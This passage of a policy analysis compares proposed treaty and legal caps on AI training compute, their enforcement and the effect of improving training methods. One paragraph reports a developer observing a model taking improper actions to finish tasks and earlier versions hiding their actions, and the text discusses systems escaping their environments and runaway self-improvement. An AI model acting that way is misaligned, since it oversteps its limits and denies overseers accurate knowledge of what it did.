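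Even if every step is right, it follows only that the cap should be below the frontier. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would also have been far below it, at a fiftieth of the largest run of 2025. The best reason to prefer 10^24 is the extra margin. Scher and colleagues want "breathing room" and a buffer in case methods keep improving. If methods improve threefold each year, the tenfold difference between the two caps adds about two years. That is useful, but it has to be weighed against the burden of policing many more runs.

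### The three comparison models

MIRI compares the cap with three models that were close to the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 is the Chinese model discussed earlier. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of it that DeepSeek trained further to reason through problems, and gpt-oss-120B is a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. The last column of the table gives the estimated computing a developer would need to match each model in December 2026, assuming the threefold yearly improvement has continued since that model's release.

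| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Multiple of the cap | FLOP to match it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 | 5 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

MIRI describes the cap as "a little lower" than the computing used to train some DeepSeek and OpenAI models, and as far lower than the computing used at the frontier. Both descriptions were accurate in 2025, because those models had come close to frontier performance with about a hundredth of the computing used in the largest training run.

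The cap looks less severe in this comparison than it does beside the largest runs. If the yearly estimate is about right, a developer who obeyed the cap today could match both DeepSeek models and come close to gpt-oss-120B. The cap would keep new models from going far beyond the level of 2025 without pushing them back to the level of 2023. This is roughly what MIRI intended. MIRI says that someone worried about job losses might want a cap so low that no new model ever surpasses the old ones, but its own aim is to prevent superintelligence.

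The figure for R1 combines V3's original training with R1's later training, but the agreement would treat these as separate runs. V3's original training would exceed the main cap, and R1's reinforcement learning would count as post-training, which has a much lower limit.

### The separate limit for old models

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP exists because a developer who starts with an existing model keeps its existing capabilities. Another 10^24 FLOP of training might make one of the best models of 2025 considerably more capable, while the same amount of training from random weights would produce only a moderately capable model.

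Scher and colleagues don't explain why they set the limit at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the main cap. It leaves plenty of room for routine fine-tuning. A company could train an existing 70-billion-weight model on about 240 billion tokens of its own documents, far more than most companies have. The limit would have blocked the reinforcement learning that so improved R1-Zero, which used about six times as many operations as the limit allows. So 10^23 seems sensible for the methods of 2025, because it falls between routine fine-tuning and training that changes what a model can do.

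The limit gets weaker the longer states wait to sign, because each new model released before then adds a stronger starting point for post-training. The limit applies to every model created before the agreement takes effect, however capable. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

### Exceptions to the cap

Miotti's treaty contains no exceptions. The MIRI agreement allows the agency to authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, driverless cars and safety testing, and for anything else its Director-General considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception. The agency would supervise any authorised run above 10^24 FLOP and could decide that certain runs in the monitored band will normally get approval.

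The case for the cap depends a good deal on the exceptions, which are the main way to recover benefits it would otherwise block. A model that plans radiotherapy or steers a car has no obvious route to superintelligence, however much computing it takes. But the text sets no upper limit on an authorised run and no test for whether a model is narrow enough, so a general model trained partly on medical textbooks could be presented as medical technology. Inspectors from two rival powers would probably be quick to suspect this, which is some protection against abuse but might also lead them to veto harmless projects.

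The clause allows for exceptions to the main cap but does not mention the lower cap on post-training. A likely applicant, such as a hospital group adapting an existing model to medical records with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would need permission to exceed the post-training cap, and it isn't clear that the agency could give it. The drafters could fix this by naming both caps in the clause.

### Objections to a cap below the frontier

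Many developers have already trained models above 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe, so critics can ask why new training at the same scale should be illegal. MIRI would answer that the next model at that scale will use better methods, and that nobody can evaluate existing models well enough to be sure how close they are to danger. The first answer is only partly convincing, because the whitelist could deal with better methods directly. If inspectors allowed only the methods of 2025, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would probably produce another gpt-oss-120B. But that result also depends on the data staying the same, and a whitelist is harder to enforce than a compute cap. Inspectors would have to recognise a new technique inside a large program, so a low cap is a reasonable safeguard in case they miss one.

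The cap is also far below any threshold in existing law. One reader of MIRI's post noted that the European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, and warned that politicians might dismiss a lower number as too extreme to discuss. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility, not safety. One of the drafters agreed and said the post focused on the safety analysis.

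The gap between the legal thresholds and those in the MIRI agreement is wider than the reader's comparison suggests, because the legal thresholds trigger duties and do not prohibit anything. The European one, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), only brings additional obligations. Its counterpart in the MIRI agreement is therefore the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousand times lower. However, this is a political objection to the number. Regulators can use a fairly high threshold to choose which models to examine, because they will look at each one more closely afterwards. The drafters want a cap that prevents a dangerous model from existing at all, so existing law gives little guidance on where to set it.

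A more serious objection is that the cap would delay AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up useful capabilities, ends the American lead in AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, perhaps for decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He also wants AI progress to slow down, but not to stop.

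Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models, that exceptions would permit many specialised ones, and that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. This is a good reply to anyone who favours racing, but it doesn't answer someone who would accept a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. That person is choosing between a lower and a higher cap, and the drafters haven't estimated how much risk the higher one would add.

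A higher cap would help safety research by giving researchers more capable models to study, and perhaps models that could do some of the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve the safety problem quickly or that anyone could trust them to try, and call reliance on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". Their own cap is also a gamble, by MIRI's account. But if automated research fails, the dangerous system will already have been built, which favours the lower cap.

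Another reader of MIRI's post argued that the cap should depend on what governments can enforce. It might be possible to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day. No government could police training runs that small, so the reader concluded that a plan should not depend on policing them. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on new chips and declared facilities to keep working at low thresholds, although more people would be able to break the rules and enforcement would be more expensive. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If they are right, a training cap of 10^24 operations is enforceable against most developers, but not reliably against a government that has already hidden a few hundred chips.

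A cap must be low enough to prevent dangerous training and high enough to enforce. If building a superintelligence takes 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^26 would not prevent it, even with perfect enforcement. If even the lowest enforceable cap would allow dangerous training, no limit on computing is enough.

### Whether existing models are still safe enough

The agreement lets people keep using every model that predates it, which makes sense only if none of those models is dangerous. In 2025 MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but did not define that sense. Barnett, who helped to draft the agreement, has since defined a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. In August 2026 Barnett still treated existing systems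 as outside this definition, but warned that companies' models "could soon be catastrophically dangerous".

The evidence on direct harm is mildly reassuring. Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026 and did not believe that it had dangerous coherent goals, though the company had seen it willing to take improper actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions hide their actions. This is a developer's judgment of its own product, and it covers the model's own inclinations, not misuse by malicious users.

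The evidence on AI research is more worrying. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a test by METR, an independent evaluator, of an early version of the same model in March 2026. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, a result beyond the range that its method can measure reliably. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

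MIRI's premise was reasonable for the models of mid-2025 but is no longer safe to assume for the best models of late 2026. A system that can do two days of skilled technical work at a time can very probably give substantial help to the people building its successors. Nobody can rule out in advance that one of those successors could cause catastrophic harm, in which case the system that helped build it would meet Barnett's definition.

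Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 GB, which fits within the 1,280 GB of memory that the agreement allows in an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, states would have to control inference as well as training. Inspectors could still control inference for a model that one company keeps in its own data centres, provided nobody has copied the weights. If developers release the weights of equally capable models before an agreement takes effect, a cap on training will come too late to contain them.

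## Training caps of 10^25 and 10^27 operations

MIRI's cap is the strictest of the recent ones. The Al Ramiah white paper mentions a ceiling ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay would prohibit training only above 10^27. At MIRI's rental estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 operations, a run at 10^25 would cost around $10 million and a run at 10^27 around $1 billion. Many start-ups could raise $10 million, but only governments and a few very large companies could spend $1 billion on a single model, so a cap of 10^27 would hardly affect anyone else.

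### The ceiling of 10^25 FLOP

Al Ramiah and colleagues give no reason of their own for 10^25, but they cite the EU AI Act and the former US order as precedents for thresholds of this kind. The pause they propose would apply above "a certain computational threshold", which they do not specify.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say more about changing the threshold than about choosing it. The simplest method is to convene a panel of experts regularly and let regulators act quickly on its advice. The European Commission already has a similar power, as it can update the AI Act's threshold without full approval from Parliament. The panel would base the new number on the capability tests mentioned earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that these tests are imprecise, so the threshold needs "a substantial safety margin", but they don't say how large the margin should be or which tests to use.

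The margin for error could matter more than the starting ceiling. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^25 operations, a new method reaches the same scores with a third of the computing, and the panel lowers the ceiling to 3.3 × 10^24. If the panel then divides by three again as a margin for error, the ceiling falls to 1.1 × 10^24, about the same as MIRI's cap.

### Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre explains the choice of 10^27 in a footnote to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay. He writes that the amount "is larger than any currently trained AI system" and that a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified as people learn how capability scales with computing. He therefore chose the number because it was well above what existing models had used, without estimating where the danger begins. A cap above existing models has a political advantage because no company has to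 withdraw a product when it takes effect.

Aguirre explains why he wants a fixed number. He distinguishes the development that states must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from the general-purpose AI that they must manage, which includes today's models. Managing AI involves grey areas and needs strong institutions. He wants a prohibition to have definitions "as crisp as possible" and limits that inspectors can verify in practice. A total number of operations meets both conditions better than a description of what a model can do.

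He writes that a computing limit probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. For systems below the cap, he relies mainly on liability law. Companies that build or host highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and each company involved could be liable for all of it. Developers could face only ordinary liability if they showed that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Licensing would follow once governments had set up regulators, with requirements ranging from notification to quantitative safety guarantees before development starts.

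Developers would have to report computing use above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first, they would send a regulator good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, they would attach cryptographically certified totals to each of a model's outputs. The totals would show whether a developer was near a cap, and a low total would help it qualify for ordinary liability.

A cap of 10^27 operations is easier to defend as part of this system than alone, but the other parts have to work. Liability is a weak deterrent against a loss of control, because a company that believes it will win the race may discount the risk of a lawsuit, and after a catastrophe there may be no court to hear one. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants it mainly because regulation takes years. Until regulation is in place, the cap would be the only hard limit.

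### The speed limit

A training cap limits how capable one model can become, but the model's owner could still run a million copies. Aguirre's second cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, limits the rate of computing used to produce a system's outputs, including when the system is made of several connected models. In the essay's summary, he says he wants the two caps to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". He warns that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. He also expects runaway progress once AI systems match human researchers at AI research. A limit on running these systems would slow that progress even if each model stayed within the training cap.

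The chapter gives no separate argument for its speed limit of 10^20 operations per second. The limit may come from the training cap, because a system running at that speed would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations. Aguirre's reporting thresholds of 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP have the same ratio, and he notes that performing 10^25 FLOP at 10^18 FLOP/s would take several months.

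The speed limit allows a 70-billion-weight model to run at 700 million tokens per second. People speak at roughly three tokens per second, so this is equivalent to more than 200 million people talking at once. A research organisation made up of AI agents could legally be larger than any company in history.

The cap also does little to limit the speed of any one agent. A single copy of that model producing 1,000 tokens per second would generate words about 300 times as fast as a person talks, yet it would use only about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of the limit. The cap therefore restricts a system's total computation per second, which is useful against huge coordinated groups of agents. To stop AI from acting faster than people can follow, a treaty would need a separate limit on each agent. Aguirre suggests that chips could refuse to run a model above a set speed, which could enforce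 such a limit.

The chapter limits "the total compute going into any AI model output" to 10^27 FLOP, which includes computing used to run the model as well as to train it. Agents that keep building on one another's work at the full speed limit would reach that cap in under four months. The cap would therefore constrain automated research, and is perhaps more important than the speed limit itself. But it constrains such research only if an inspector can tell when one output depends on an earlier one, which is the difficulty with Aguirre's wide counting rule.

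Aguirre admits that his fixed numbers will become outdated. Both caps are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate". He cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. He estimates that enough B200s to reach the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $5 million in 2025. At that rate of decline, they would cost about $840,000 in 2030, and the rule would cover many more firms. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

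### The licences in *A Narrow Path*

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* has a lower level that requires licences and an upper level that prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and computing faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, describes the licences. National AI safety institutes would become independent regulators and issue three kinds of licence.

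| Licence | Who needs it | When | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI developers | Above 10^25 FLOP | Submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track hardware and check customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | No number; approval is automatic unless capabilities rise significantly | Show that the modified model still follows the safety rules |

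The regulator would also prohibit some systems at any scale: superintelligence, systems that can escape their designated environment, AI that improves other AI, and systems without a convincing argument for their safety. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP could therefore be illegal, so the exact licensing threshold matters less. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face criminal prosecution.

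The brief gives no reason for either 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s, but the second threshold helps enforce the first. A data centre just below the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. Anyone who wants to finish such a run in a few months needs a larger facility, whose operator must hold a licence and know who the customer is. That operator is likely to notice if a developer fails to apply for a training licence, and has a reason to act because its own licence is at risk.

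At the higher level, the speed limit is far stricter than the training cap. If the limit applies to a single data centre, a developer working at half of 10^19 FLOP/s would perform only about 4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Reaching the 10^27 cap would take more than six years. GPT-4 would have taken about 51 days, but the largest run of 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have taken over three years. In practice, *A Narrow Path* would probably stop runs ten or twenty times smaller than Aguirre's essay would, although their training caps are the same. The main way to avoid the speed limit would be to spread a run over several data centres, so the rule would have to count them together.

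Miotti and Bilge, who both co-wrote the plan, had earlier favoured much lower caps. Miotti's 2023 treaty would have regulated systems above 10^21 FLOP and prohibited them above 10^24. Scholefield and colleagues report that Bilge's blueprint would have prohibited all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a joint international laboratory developing models between 10^23 and that limit. The plan's cap of 10^27 FLOP is 1,000 times as high as Miotti's and 40 times as high as Bilge's.

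The 10^27 cap is hard to reconcile with the goal of *A Narrow Path*, which is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over six years 10^24 operations will achieve what 10^27 achieve now. A regulator would have to cut the cap a thousandfold in that time just to hold capability constant, with almost 14 years still to go. ControlAI provides for a safety board that can redefine the thresholds, but the board would have to do so often.

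### A treaty that leaves the number open

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no training cap and leaves its audit threshold to the safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no number, though they call finding the right one a priority. The institutes could also add measures other than computing, and the treaty would not exempt an international laboratory of the kind Bilge proposed.

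Crossing the threshold would only subject a model to audits at intervals during its development. Whether development could continue would depend on a judgement about that model.

An earlier post, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, promoted this as a way to address existential risk without "unnecessarily obstructing AI development right now". One reader objected that it left the safety institutes to work out the crucial details later. The objection is fair, although the missing threshold is the lesser problem. The institutes would waste some audits if they set it too low, and could correct it within months if they set it too high. Defining "unacceptable" later is harder. Scholefield and colleagues themselves doubt that present tests can show a model to be safe, so two institutes could look at the same results and disagree about whether to stop.

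### Numbers already in law

Existing laws use similar numbers for less restrictive purposes, as the table shows. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can avoid the extra duties by rebutting the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the newest of the three laws.

| Level | Document | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
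| 10^25 FLOP | Aguirre | Reporting and registration |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI | Training licence |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Closer scrutiny, as an example |
| 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023, since rescinded | Reporting to the government |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Published safety information and incident reports |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre | Prohibition |

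Several drafters cite these precedents. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the European law, the US order and SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, that had a threshold of 10^26 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the European law and the US order. Aguirre cites the US order as a less detailed version of his reporting rule and wants a stronger one to replace it. He says the European law does little to stop companies from developing superintelligence. ControlAI's brief instead cites the voluntary commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

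The legal thresholds have no deep scientific basis either. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the US figure "arbitrary". While the US order was in force, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model met the California threshold then under discussion, though some companies had probably started building one. The lower European threshold already covered systems in use. American officials had set their threshold just above the level of the most advanced models, much as Aguirre later did with his cap.

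That is a reasonable place for a reporting rule. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats such thresholds as a way to identify the models that deserve regulators' attention, and a regulator who looks at a harmless model can simply let it go. A ban has no such review. A hospital group training a harmless model for reading scans with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to fill in forms under a reporting rule at 10^25, but would have to abandon the project under a cap at the same level. This is a reason to set a ban higher than a reporting threshold, though the need to stop dangerous models before they exist is a reason to set it lower. Drafters therefore can't assume that a number from a reporting law will suit a ban.

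The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts for their views on 98 statements. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding when a system needs more scrutiny, when it needs more safeguards and when to pause its development. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares possible thresholds with the frontier, which it put at 10^25 FLOP in early 2025. It considers a threshold of 10^24 the most cautious, though it may burden developers unnecessarily. A threshold of 10^25 may already allow dangerous capabilities, and one of 10^26 allows new capabilities that are hard to predict. By the paper's estimate, a cap of 10^27 was a hundred times the frontier when Aguirre proposed it. The paper considers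 the amount of computing most useful as a first filter before closer evaluation, which again suits a reporting rule better than a ban.

### What the caps would have stopped

The table compares the thresholds with actual models. Most of the figures are estimates that *Data-Centric AI Governance* collected in 2024. The figures for gpt-oss-120B and the largest run of 2025 were given earlier.

| Model | Training FLOP | Highest threshold crossed |
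|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | None |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | 10^25 at most |
| Largest run of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

A cap of 10^25 operations would have blocked GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed gpt-oss-120B in 2025, even though gpt-oss-120B was close to the frontier at the time. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed everything in the table.

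The entry for Claude comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

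By these figures, a developer could have advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* allow. The cap would therefore not have slowed development of the models that led Amodei to call for a slower pace. Aguirre chose the number because it exceeded the computation used to train any existing model, which is now the main argument against it.

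He could hardly have foreseen this from the trend. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite data showing that the computing used for top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a largest run of 5 × 10^26 in 2025 would have grown to about 2 × 10^27 in 2026, above the 10^27 cap. Some company may have exceeded the cap, since Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models, and none of OpenAI's or Google's. But if one company can reach the frontier with under 10^26 FLOP, its rivals could try to do the same under a treaty that stops only runs above 10^27.

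The same figures are also a problem for laws that start at 10^26 operations. A model that advances the frontier with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold in SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also uses 10^26 in its blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model of that size, and would let the government ask a court to halt development if other safeguards fail. This definition helps because one large run brings the whole company under the law, but a company that kept every run below 10^26 would not be covered.

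Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for US legislation, which would cover more of these models. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would impose costs on smaller developers. The objection has some merit. At MIRI's rental rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 reduces the cost of the smallest covered run from about $100 million to about $10 million, and a company that can only just afford a $10 million run may have no compliance department. How much this matters depends on what the law requires of developers. Reporting the size of the run and the results of a few tests would cost very little compared with $10 million of computing, but repeated outside audits could take a noticeable share of the budget.

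Lawmakers could reduce the burden without raising the threshold by reserving the expensive duties for large companies. SB 53 does this, with stricter requirements for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. ARI likewise wants to regulate only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". An exemption based on revenue would make less sense in a treaty that bans dangerous training, since a developer's small size doesn't make its model safer.

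## What the limits leave uncounted

Two developers can each use 10^24 operations and end up with very different models because one has better methods, better data or an older model to start from. None of these advantages adds to the count. The drafts include other rules meant to address them, and acknowledge most, but not all, of the gaps.

### How fast training methods improve

MIRI took its estimate of threefold a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted scaling laws to more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. The computing needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction by a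 factor of between 5.3 and 1.8. The study covers pre-training only.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold by a different route. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. On that scale, a model's capability C depends on its training operations F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra computing and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained the same way, in three generations of its LLaMA family, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a model one year later therefore takes about one-sixth as much computing, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

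The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. One generation of LLaMA implies a fourfold improvement a year, another implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP. The middle columns give the computing a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods available at the starting date. The last two columns give the cap that would keep capability constant.

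| Time | Worth at 3× a year | Worth at 6× a year | Cap to stand still at 3× | Cap to stand still at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If training methods became six times as efficient each year, the largest legal run after three years would achieve as much as a run nearly half the size of 2025's largest would using today's methods. To keep legal runs from achieving more over time, the cap would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI wants runs reported, in a little over two and a half years. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the cap would have to fall below that level in a little over four years.

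Some of this drift has already happened. Scher and colleagues judged 10^24 FLOP safe with the methods of mid-2025. Sixteen months later, the same amount of computing achieves about 4 times as much at the lower rate and 11 times as much at the higher one. At the higher rate, a developer who obeyed the cap today could train a model well beyond gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Higher estimates and a reason for caution

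MIRI's later *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of a series of benchmark scores, the analysis finds the least computing anyone had used to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum fell. The author's guess for the following year is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

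A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves computing from training to inference. Both agreed, however, that threefold was too low. They also expected someone to match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, with far less computing a year later. The author forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the reader 3 × 10^23, both well within MIRI's cap.

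This analysis measures how fast developers catch up to an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower can train on the leading model's outputs and already knows that the capability is achievable. The catch-up rate and the rate of progress at the frontier both matter under the MIRI agreement. People may keep using existing models, so new models below the cap could approach the level of the best old ones at the faster catch-up rate. Progress beyond any existing model would depend on the frontier rate, which is slower and less certain.

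Other estimates don't settle how fast algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that agree on roughly threefold to fourfold a year, but one is about pre-training, one is a guess by Amodei and one comes from the prices of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and reports error bars in the literature from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

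A treaty may slow the drift by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new designs in small experiments. Most of the improvement came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Epoch AI puts it at 6-fold at 10^15 operations, 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 and, by extrapolation, more than 20,000-fold at 10^23. So part of what looks like steady progress in methods may have come from developers making their runs bigger, which a cap would stop.

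That is encouraging for the drafters, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the last figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The same finding suggests that progress is less steady than the table above implies. If it comes in rare jumps, a cap might hold for years and then fail within months. Scher and colleagues worry about this too. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress, and they expect little warning of the next such jump.

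### Banning the research

The MIRI agreement tries to stop methods from improving at all. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise capability or cut the computing needed
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

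The agency would classify each restricted project as "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited" research, which states must not fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

To check compliance, inspectors from the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from banned ones. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are so few key people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

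The precedents cited for restricting AI research include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments. Neither closely resembles AI research. Nuclear weapons research needs rare materials, and the Asilomar rules were voluntary and covered experiments that few scientists wanted to do. AI researchers, by contrast, publish openly and routinely work on improving training methods.

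The experiments are also small. The largest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^18 operations, would take one H100 about half an hour at half its top speed. No computing limit in any draft would restrict research at that scale. The limits would make it hard to find methods that help only in very large runs, because nobody could test them. A team that discovered a promising idea on one chip would have to guess whether it still worked in a run a million times larger.

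The whitelist of approved methods is the second barrier. If someone invented a better method in secret, inspectors would refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP that used it. The list would have to cover network design, tokenization, data selection and generation, and the training procedure. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers can use any method. If efficiency improved twentyfold a year, then in about eighteen months a run of that size would match a 10^24 FLOP run that used the original methods.

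MIRI also acknowledges that the research ban will be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research become widespread. An agency can interview 5,000 people, but it has no similar way to question copies of a model on somebody's server.

The third substitute is to lower the limits, which all the main drafts allow in some form. The agency would then need to know how far to lower them. After two years of progress at threefold a year, the cap would need to be 1.1 × 10^23, but at twentyfold a year it would need to be 2.5 × 10^21. With today's evidence, experts could reasonably disagree about which cap is right.

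Aguirre's proposal includes no research ban. The agency he proposes could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, but he accepts that the amount of computing might become "largely irrelevant" and that governments would then have to regulate by capability or risk. To prepare for that, he proposes tiers based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would need approval of its safety plan before training a system strong in all three, even far below the cap. The tiers would cover powerful systems that a limit on operations cannot, but they require predicting a system's capabilities before it is trained, and the difficulty of doing that is why the drafters chose to limit computing.

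### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, it should have risen a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement comes from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the text, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of material written by other models to teach the skills they want. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

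OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Any count of operations would treat the two as equals. (Better algorithms also contributed, and nobody has separated the two causes cleanly.)

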